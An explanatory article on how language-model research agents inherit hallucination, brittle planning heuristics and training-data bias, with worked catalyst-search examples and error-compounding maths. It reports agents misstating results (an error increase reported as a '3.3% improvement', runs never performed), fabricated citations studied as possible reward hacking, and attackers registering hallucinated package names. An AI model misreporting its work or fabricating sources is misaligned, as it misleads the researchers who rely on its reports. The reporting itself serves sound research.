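# Hallucination, planning heuristics and training-data bias in language-model agents that run scientific experiments

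## What is a language-model research agent, and what does it take over from its model?

A research agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to plan, run and interpret experiments. Most of these experiments are computational: the agent writes code, starts simulations, searches databases and reads the results. Some agents also control laboratory robots. The agent's decisions come from a model that learned from text, so the agent inherits three of that model's weaknesses. The model produces false statements, plans by rules of thumb that fail outside familiar cases, and reproduces the biases in its training texts.

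### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that computes how probable each word or part of a word is to come next in a text. Developers set its internal numbers, called weights, by training it to predict the next word across a very large collection of books, web pages, papers and code. They then train it further to follow instructions. To answer a question, the model picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. After "At sea level water boils at 100 degrees", it assigns nearly all the probability to "Celsius". It uses the same procedure to give the melting point of an obscure alloy, which the training texts may have mentioned once or never.

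On its own, a model runs no experiments. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, name two things that other software must add at a minimum: memory that carries the state of the work from one call of the model to the next, and tools that act on the world outside it. That software is the scaffold. It runs a simple loop:

1. The scaffold writes a prompt containing the goal, a description of each tool and the record of the run so far.
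2. The model returns text, usually some reasoning followed by a tool call, such as a request to simulate a reaction at 600 kelvin.
3. The scaffold executes the call and collects the result, which may be a number, a table or an error message.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit.

The trace is the full record of reasoning, tool calls and results. An agent can have very few tools. Coscientist, a 2023 chemistry agent that ran on GPT-4, had four commands: search the web, run Python code, look up documentation and carry out an experiment (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Scientific Intelligence*). In all such systems, a result can affect the next decision only as a few more lines of text in the prompt, and those lines compete with everything the model learned in training.

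Programs that reason about experiments are much older than language models. The first prototype of DENDRAL dates from 1965. Its task was to find "the most plausible hypothesis of organic structure" for a given mass spectrum, a measurement of the fragments into which a molecule breaks (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969, *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*). Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) explain in *DENDRAL* that one algorithm enumerated every arrangement of the atoms that the rules of chemical valence allow, and rules of thumb from practising chemists then cut the list down. The developers kept the rules in a separate knowledge base, which they could edit without changing the rest of the program. If DENDRAL went wrong, a chemist could look for the step and the rule responsible.

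A language model's weights contain no line reading "try platinum first" that a chemist could delete. The model's behaviour comes from statistical regularities picked up in training, as *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) points out in its comparison with DENDRAL. A trace is useful because it shows the reasoning the model wrote down, but it does not show the computation that produced those words. DENDRAL was easier to inspect, but it handled only one kind of problem, and experts spent years supplying its knowledge by hand.

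### What comes from the model and what from the scaffold

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is everything in the agent except the model. "Scaffold" is a near-synonym that, in its broad sense, covers the same layer. Some engineers use the word only for the part that exists before the run starts, but Gertler and colleagues note that the software keeps rebuilding that part during the run, so the distinction is hard to maintain.

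Ríos-García and colleagues write the same division as an equation. Let *s* be the situation at some step, meaning the task plus the history so far, and let *a* be a possible next action. Then

π_agent(*a* | *s*) = *f*( π_model(*a* | *s*), π_scaffold(*a* | *s*) )

Each π is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The model's policy determines which words it produces, including the words of a tool call. The scaffold's policy determines how the prompt looks, where tool calls go and what stays in memory. The tools are part of the environment, so two agents can work in the same laboratory and differ only in model or only in scaffold.

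Both the model and the scaffold affect an agent's results. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of 50 programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another, or about one task solved against six, according to Gertler and colleagues. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that on other programming tests, a newer model in an unchanged scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, and a different scaffold raised GPT-4o's score from 23.2% to 38.8%. The model may matter more, relative to the scaffold, in scientific tasks. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4% of the explained variation in success to the model's measured reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold, but they compared only two scaffolds.

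An agent inherits a weakness from its model if the model has that weakness before anyone adds a scaffold. For example, if a model gives a wrong melting point when a user simply asks for it, an agent built on that model inherits the error. But if a scaffold shortens the record to save space and drops the result of run 7, and the agent then repeats run 7, the fault is in the scaffold, and a better scaffold removes it. The distinction is not always clear, because developers now train models together with particular scaffolds, so some behaviors come from the combination. A scaffold can also prevent an inherited error without changing the model, for instance by making the agent look up every melting point.

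### The three weaknesses

A **hallucination** is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources or data. It may be wrong about the world, such as an incorrect melting point, or it may contradict material the model was given, as when the yield in a log file is 61% but the agent writes 71% in its summary. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses the word much more broadly, for errors in an agent's reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication. Under that definition, a badly chosen experiment can count as a hallucination. The narrower definition is more useful for research agents, because a plan can be poor even if every statement in it is true.

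Many such plans come from **brittle planning heuristics**. A planning heuristic is a rule of thumb an agent uses to pick its next step, such as "stay close to the best result so far". Using heuristics is not in itself a defect, and DENDRAL relied on them. A heuristic is brittle when it works in familiar cases but fails in others without any sign of failure.

**Training-data bias** is a model's tendency towards whatever its training texts favour. The model is more likely to suggest a compound discussed in ten thousand papers than one discussed in three, regardless of which suits the task better.

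These differ from ordinary coding bugs. A loop that skips the last row of a table gives a wrong answer whoever wrote it, and a patch fixes it. The categories can overlap. If an agent's code calls a library function that does not exist because the name sounded right, the error is a bug caused by a hallucination. Experimenters still have practical reasons to separate the two. In a robotic catalysis study at the University of Liverpool, *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues logged the language model's errors separately from errors in the surrounding workflow.

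A system deceives deliberately only if it has the true value available and produces a false one in order to mislead. A model can hallucinate a constant without any such aim, because it fills gaps in what it learned with likely words. The two can look identical from the outside, and finding the right number in the trace but the wrong one in the report does not settle which occurred.

### Twenty runs to find a catalyst

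In an invented example, an agent has 20 simulation runs to find the best catalyst and temperature for a reaction. It can choose from six catalysts (platinum, palladium, nickel, copper, cobalt oxide and molybdenum nitride) and ten temperatures, from 350 to 800 kelvin in steps of 50. Few people have studied molybdenum nitride for this reaction. Each run returns the yield of one combination, so the agent can test a third of the 60 combinations. Heat speeds up the reaction, but too much destroys the product, so each catalyst has its own best temperature. The best combination, which the agent doesn't know, is molybdenum nitride at 700 kelvin, with a yield of 80%. Platinum's highest yield is 61%, at 600 kelvin.

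In *Catalyst-Agent* (Chandrasekhar, Ock and Barati Farimani, 2026), the model GPT-5.2 picks a candidate material, uses a tool to compute how strongly the reacting molecules bind to its surface, and compares the result with a target. If the result narrowly misses the target, the model swaps or removes an atom, or strains the crystal, and computes the binding strength again.

Before the first run, the agent already has expectations about the six catalysts, which are called its prior. A prior can help a great deal. When Chandrasekhar and colleagues replaced the agent's selections with random ones, the success rate fell to between 0% and 17%, depending on the reaction. But a prior can be of little use for reactions that have not been studied much. In the benchmarks in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025), language models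 did better than statistical search on well-studied classes of reaction but worse on classes with little literature.

Once results arrive, the agent must choose between exploitation and exploration for each further run. Exploitation means testing the options that already look best, such as platinum at 650 kelvin after a good result at 600. Exploration means testing options it knows little about. The agent needs both, because it may never test the best catalyst if it only exploits, and it will use up its runs on poor ones if it only explores.

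Bayesian optimisation turns this choice into arithmetic, and chemists use it widely where experiments are expensive and data scarce. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, divide the method into two parts. A surrogate model, a statistical stand-in for the experiment, predicts a mean yield μ for each option together with a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. An acquisition function then combines the two into a score, and the option with the highest score gets the next run. One common choice is

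score = μ + β × σ

where a larger β gives more weight to exploration.

Suppose that after eight runs the surrogate predicts a 62% yield for platinum at 650 kelvin, with a standard deviation of 2, and 52% for molybdenum nitride at 700 kelvin, with a standard deviation of 10. With β = 2, the scores are 62 + 4 = 66 and 52 + 20 = 72, so the search tries molybdenum nitride for the first time, although its predicted yield is ten points lower. With β = 0.5, the scores are 63 and 57, and the search stays with platinum. If the molybdenum nitride run returns 80%, the predictions for that compound at nearby temperatures rise, and the search moves there. If it returns 40%, the search goes back to platinum, having lost one run.

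The uncertainties come from the surrogate, usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby options have correlated results. Under one standard formula, the results at two temperatures a distance *d* apart have a correlation of exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²), where the length-scale ℓ sets how fast the correlation fades. If ℓ is 50 kelvin, the result at 600 kelvin has a correlation of 0.61 with the result at 650 and 0.0003 with the result at 800. One good run at 600 therefore leaves the result at 800 almost as uncertain as before, and the score accounts for that uncertainty. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) warns that if the surrogate fits the material or the measurement noise badly, the search may keep returning to conditions that look promising only because of noise.

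A language model that proposes the next run in words doesn't have to do any of this arithmetic itself. It can write code to do the arithmetic, or the scaffold can provide a tool for it. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) built an agent in which a separate program runs the Bayesian loop, while the model sets up the campaign and steps in when something needs interpretation.

### How each weakness changes the search

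*A wrong constant.* The simulation needs each catalyst's activation energy, the energy barrier that the reaction has to cross. For molybdenum nitride the correct value is 80 kilojoules per mole, but the agent enters 90 from memory. The reaction rate is proportional to exp(−*E*/*RT*), where *E* is the activation energy, *R* the gas constant and *T* the temperature, so at 600 kelvin the error makes the simulated reaction about 7.4 times too slow. The agent discards the catalyst as a result. More runs would not help, since each would use the same wrong value.

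*Staying near the first good result.* In this case every constant is right. The third run happens to test platinum at 600 kelvin and returns 61%. The agent spends the remaining 17 runs on platinum's nine other temperatures and then on palladium, a close chemical relative. The measurements are all correct, but the heuristic has changed which runs the agent chooses, so it never tests the best catalyst.

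The agent starts with platinum because chemists have written so much about it, and gives molybdenum nitride only one run, at 350 kelvin, where it barely reacts. This training-data bias affects which catalysts get a fair trial and how much evidence the agent needs before it gives up its favourite. It would pull the agent back to platinum even if copper had better results, whereas an agent that only tends to stay near its first success would stay near copper. Relabelling the catalysts A to F, with no clue to their chemistry, would remove the pull towards platinum but not the tendency to stay near a first success.

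All of these runs can end in the same report: platinum, 600 kelvin, 61%. A reader who sees only that line cannot tell whether an error produced it, or which one. The Liverpool study had a similar problem in experiments with real chemicals. According to Möller and colleagues' summary, the language model concentrated on a narrow subset of the possible formulations and made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. A team of chemists with the same budget of 160 experiments searched more widely and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two separate runs of the model. The chemists spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning, compared with about one hour for the agent.

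## Why do language models state false things, and what form does this take in an experiment?

An agent that needs an activation energy for molybdenum nitride will get a number from its model whether or not the training texts contained one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this to two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, which leads it to make some false statements even if every training text was true. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but developers judge models mostly by tests on which a guess scores better than "I don't know".

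### Errors from true training texts

The argument rests on a comparison between writing true statements and recognising them. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid (*V*) and the rest errors (*E*), and build a test from it. Half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training texts, and half are errors picked at random. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can serve as the judge: count it as answering "valid" if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and "invalid" otherwise. Let err_iiv (for "is it valid") be the share of the test it gets wrong, and err the share of false statements when the same model writes freely. Then

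err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. An error that the model rates above the threshold accounts for 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much. A valid statement that the model rates below the threshold also counts as a mistake, with half the weight it has in the training texts. If the model's probabilities match the texts overall, statements below the threshold have the same total probability in the model as in the texts. The valid ones get at most 1/|*E*| each, so together they get at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

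Both correction terms are often small. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.005. The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share those statements have in the training texts. With δ at 0.01, a model that gets a quarter of the test wrong must produce errors at least 48% of the time. Pretraining keeps δ low, because if the gap were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which the bound allows only because that model's δ is large. The bound is therefore strong for models fresh from pretraining, but later training can in principle raise δ until the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

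Some facts follow no pattern, and for these the number of times a fact occurs in training matters most. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already derived a bound for them, and the 2025 paper extends it to questions and abstentions. A singleton is a question that the training data answer exactly once. If sr is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples *N*, then with a probability of at least 99%

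err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where min|*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Suppose a fifth of a billion birthday examples are singletons. The two middle terms then come to about 0.005 each, and a well-calibrated model gets at least 19% of birthdays wrong. With only 10,000 examples the third term alone is 0.90 and the bound is empty.

The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear only once in its training data. Their share matters because it can be used to estimate how much is missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the examples appear only once, then about a fifth of future questions will concern people who never appeared in the data. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

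The singleton argument does not explain invented references well. Authors advertise their papers in many places, so few references should be singletons (facts that appear only once in the training data), yet models often invent them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the work, that the argument gives only a minimum error rate. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but it means the singleton argument explains little of the best-documented kind of hallucination.

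In one version of the 2023 result, the bound weakened as the training set grew, so enough data might have removed hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that more data alone cannot remove it as long as the model keeps producing statements that were not in its training data. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but much less so for a melting point, which neighbouring compounds help to predict, or a sum that the model can work out. In an experiment, the theory therefore applies most to bare facts such as measured constants, names and version numbers.

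Whether hallucination is inevitable depends partly on whether declining to answer counts as hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with a computable truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, and give the counterexample of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This program never states anything false, even though its output doesn't match the truth on most inputs.

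### Why guessing pays

If a benchmark gives zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and would guess 4 of the other 40 correctly. Guessing gives it 64 points and 36 false statements, while abstaining gives it 60 points and no false statements. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave a little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

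The proposed repair is to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects). At 80% confidence an answer is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and at 70% it is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. An agent that is 30% sure of its activation energy would lose 1.8 points on average by entering it, and should leave the field open or look the value up. Under plain accuracy it should enter the number.

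Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42. With one point deducted per error, the same answers scored 0.28 with the safeguard and 0.05 without it. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard helped all four models at every penalty tested. At penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without it, so they would have done better by never answering.

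This experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard, but not that such scores caused the models to hallucinate. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, comes closer to testing this, using 900 questions and twelve open-weight models at different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in purely pretrained models to 56.7% in models with later training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the models with later training but not in the pretrained ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. However, Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it wasn't. Models that have learned to follow instructions may instead supply citations just because someone asked for them. Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive explanation is "possibly,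 but not proven", because the study didn't vary the reward during training.

Other groups have started to train on the threshold rule. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its trained models' hallucination rate on hard mathematics problems dropped quickly as the stated threshold rose, and reached zero at a threshold of 1. A model can reach zero just by declining every question, however. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) adds that a fixed penalty during training teaches only one threshold. A research agent needs several, because a wrong guess at a plot colour does no harm but a wrong activation energy can ruin a whole search.

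### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures this directly. It has 6,000 difficult questions with short answers, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, software and science. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues explain in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the models get no tools and no documents, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. The firm then computes

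hallucination rate = incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + abstained)

The denominator of the hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. In late 2025, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave false answers to about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it gave false answers to about 22% of all questions.

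Hallucination rates still differ widely among leading models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Its October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate does not prove that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in one set of Artificial Analysis standings, at 1%.

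Companies' own figures can look quite different. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% within about three hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said its fixes made the numbers a better estimate of the model's performance. Neither number is comparable with the 59% unless the questions, tools and denominator are the same. For a research agent, AA-Omniscience most closely matches the situation where the model fills in a value without looking it up.

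### False statements in computational work

The simplest example is a wrong constant. One question in AA-Omniscience is about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, and Jackson and colleagues give 28.0 as an example of an incorrect one. A furnace simulation that used 28.0 would overstate the fuel's energy by 13% without raising an error. A model can also give a correct number with the wrong unit. The heating value is about 28.8 in megajoules per kilogram, and labelling that number as million Btu per short ton would be an even larger error.

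An invented function is less dangerous, because the program usually stops with an error message when it reaches the call. An invented software package can be worse. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether the packages it relied on existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models, and 21.7% of those named by open models, did not exist. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

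Invented package names are a security risk because anyone can register an unused name in the public package registries. An attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them, and an agent that runs the install command will fetch it. The names are fairly predictable. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced an invented package, 43% of the invented names appeared in all ten repeats. In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package called "huggingface-cli", a name that models kept suggesting, and counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months (*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*).

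A model can also misstate a result that is available to it. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that writes machine-learning papers. In one paper, the agent reported a "3.3% improvement" when an error measure, for which lower values were better, had risen from 0.090 to 0.093. Rare facts don't explain this mistake, since the model had both numbers. In a simpler example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, got it right. Such misreadings depend heavily on the model, and better reasoning can remove them. An agent may also report results of experiments it never ran, which is a separate problem.

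### Invented references

Fabricated references are the only kind of false statement that researchers have counted on a large scale, because they can check whether a cited paper exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models. The models produced no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for sources, so they fabricated citations only when asked to cite. An agent that writes a paper always has to cite sources.

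*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for made-up references among 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. The team searched for each title in two large indexes and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to discard entries that were not academic works and to repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They looked those up in Google Scholar.

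A cited title that can't be found may still be real, and some references went unmatched long before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the rate of unmatched references up to late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess above it. This lets them estimate how many references are invented without judging each one.

| Collection | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
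|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends held to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most appeared alone or with a few others in an otherwise normal reference list, which makes them hard to spot. An estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of their invented references remained.

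The evidence that language models caused the increase is indirect but fairly strong. The increase followed the spread of the models, and arXiv subfields with more signs of machine-assisted writing had more unmatched references (correlation 0.44). The method cannot distinguish papers written by agents from papers whose human authors pasted in a chatbot's suggestions. It also misses real papers cited for claims they do not make, which Zhao and colleagues consider the more common problem.

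### What retrieval and tools remove

In retrieval, the scaffold searches a database or the web and adds the results to the prompt. If a database lists molybdenum nitride's activation energy as 80 kilojoules per mole, the model can copy the value instead of guessing. Studies that Kalai and colleagues review found fewer hallucinations with search. Other tools help in a similar way. A calculator replaces recalled arithmetic, a unit library detects mismatched conversions, and a reference index shows whether a title exists.

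An agent with access to tools may still use them badly. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with a poor sense of its own knowledge may call tools it doesn't need and skip the ones it does, and that searching a subject well takes some knowledge of it. A search can also return the wrong document. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools, all of which searched for sources before answering.

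Even when a model uses retrieval, its confidence is still a poor guide to its accuracy. In *CalibraRL*, a 2026 paper on such models, the two differed by about 32 percentage points on average before the proposed training, and many wrong answers had confidence above 0.8. A scaffold that accepted every answer above that level would accept those errors, and the agent would base its next steps on them.

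Tools are best at catching errors that make something fail. A missing function stops the program, but the program can still run with a wrong constant of the right order of magnitude or an invented package that an attacker has since registered. Some values are not in any database because nobody has measured them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions have no available answer, regardless of model size or search quality. For an unmeasured catalyst, the agent can compute an estimate and label it as one, or record the value as unknown. If its training rewarded only correct answers, however, that training favored giving a plausible number from memory.

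## How does one false statement affect the rest of a run?

In the catalyst search, one wrong activation energy spoils every later simulation of molybdenum nitride. The final report may still be right if the agent finds the mistake in time or if nothing important depends on it. How often that happens depends on how fast errors appear, how fast the agent repairs them, and whether the model makes more errors when its earlier ones are in its context.

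### Errors that stay

In the simplest model, every step is right with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the run. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the length at which success falls to *s*:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If the agent gets each step right with probability *p* = 0.99, its chance of making no errors falls to one half after 69 steps (−0.693 divided by −0.01005). With *p* = 0.999, this takes 693 steps. If each of the 20 runs in the catalyst search takes five steps, the search has 100 steps, and the agent completes all of them without an error 37% of the time with *p* = 0.99 and 90% of the time with *p* = 0.999.

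The computer scientist Yann LeCun drew a pessimistic conclusion from similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic one in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. When *p* is close to 1, the formula gives *n* as roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*) for a success rate of one half, so a model that makes a tenth of the errors can complete ten times as many steps. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% therefore increases *n* from 69 steps to 693, even though the gain looks small on a test of single questions.

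A scaffold can also raise *p* without a better model. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that computed MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 dependent tool calls. Each basic step was sampled several times, and the most common answer was used. By the formula, a model that is right 99% of the time would finish 196 steps without error in only 14% of runs. Taking the majority answer from three samples with independent errors would make each step right 99.97% of the time and 94% of runs successful. But samples from one model often share errors. For example, a majority vote would have accepted many of the invented package names in Spracklen and colleagues' test because they appeared in every repeat.

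### Errors that the agent can repair

Real agents do sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. Let *e* be the probability that a clean run becomes corrupted at a given step, and *r* the probability that the agent repairs a corrupted one. If a share *c* of runs is corrupted now, the share after the next step is

*c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*e*

This stops changing when as many runs recover as go bad, that is, when *cr* = (1 − *c*)*e*. The long-run corrupted share is therefore

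*c* = *e* / (*e* + *r*)

If a clean run has a 2% chance of becoming corrupted at each step (*e* = 0.02) and a corrupted run has a 10% chance of being repaired (*r* = 0.10), the share of runs that are corrupted levels off at 17%. With the same error rate and a 1% chance of repair (*r* = 0.01), it levels off at 67%. The difference is much smaller in short runs. Among runs that start clean, 15% are corrupted after 20 steps at the higher repair rate and 30% at the lower one. After 100 steps, the figures are 17% and 63%. A developer who tests an agent only on short tasks may therefore not see that it rarely repairs its errors.

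The long-run share depends only on the ratio of *e* to *r*, so multiplying the repair rate by ten has the same effect as dividing the error rate by ten. Adding checks to an agent is usually easier than improving its model. A check that runs every *k* steps and catches a share *q* of errors gives a repair rate of about *q*/*k*, so catching half the errors every five steps gives a rate of 0.10. An error lasts 1/*r* steps on average, which is ten steps at a repair rate of 0.10 and a hundred at 0.01. If the agent corrects the activation energy at run 12, it still has to repeat the earlier molybdenum nitride runs, which the budget may not allow, so it should check constants before the first run.

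The formula is misleading if some errors are much harder to repair than others. Suppose half of new errors have a repair rate of 0.19 and the other half 0.01. The average is still 0.10, but the long-run corrupted share is 51%, because the hard-to-repair errors accumulate. Checks that catch only the easy-to-repair errors would leave most of that share in place.

Measurements suggest that repair is this uneven. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 traces of agents doing desktop and web tasks. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors without help, including 54.8% of those in desktop tasks and 32.8% of those in web tasks. Repairs were usually quick, taking a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78. Almost half of the errors were still there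 when the trace ended.

Repair rates also differed by model. On desktop tasks where all three models tested made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.4%. Partial repair seems to have helped little. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. Task difficulty may explain part of the gap, since agents are more likely both to repair every error and to finish when a task is easy.

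A wrong click usually shows on the screen, but a wrong activation energy produces a yield that looks normal. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors such as a rejected command, but they did much worse at multi-stage work and at keeping track of details when no error message prompted them. The lower of the two repair rates is probably more realistic for silent errors in an experiment.

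Having the model check its own work is not a dependable substitute for such a signal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites evidence that self-correction without an outside check does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. It also describes the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-correction is especially bad at fixing. If that is right, *e* and *r* would both fall as models improve, and the corrupted share would fall less than the drop in the error rate suggests.

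### Do errors breed more errors?

Both formulas assume that the chance of a new error stays the same throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption by giving each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to 100 common five-letter words. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running sum and report the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

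Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of the openly available models in this part of the study, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy would make an error in about half of its runs by turn 15 if it got about 95.5% of turns right. Qwen3-32B started well above that, but its accuracy per turn fell during the run. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the fall was not just old errors carried forward.

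Two possible causes were the growing length of the prompt and what Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to err when its earlier errors are in the prompt. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of these was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than at turn 1, which shows an effect of length. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further, although the prompt stayed the same length. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but also got worse when the history contained errors.

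Pretraining likely explains why a model's errors lead to more errors, since a text full of wrong sums most probably continues with another wrong sum. The same tendency to continue a pattern lets a model pick up a task from a few correct examples in its prompt.

Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether the history was all correct or all wrong when they ran in reasoning mode, which has them write out intermediate thoughts before they answer. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards correct results over likely continuations, and because old reasoning is removed from the prompt. They also noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. A research agent often can't ignore its earlier answers, because it has to use the results of run 7 to choose run 8, so the finding may not carry over fully to experiments.

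Simpler remedies worked less well. Gemma3 models that were prompted, rather than trained, to write out their steps still conditioned on their errors. Telling these models to recheck the total at each turn helped at first, but the extra text soon filled the prompt and accuracy collapsed. Deleting all but the most recent turns did help, because the task requires nothing older than the last total. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithms, likewise found that isolating the steps from one another improved reliability more than just shortening the prompt. Its method keeps some local context so that the model can still correct errors. An experiment requires more of its history than a running sum does, so the scaffold has to select which parts to keep.

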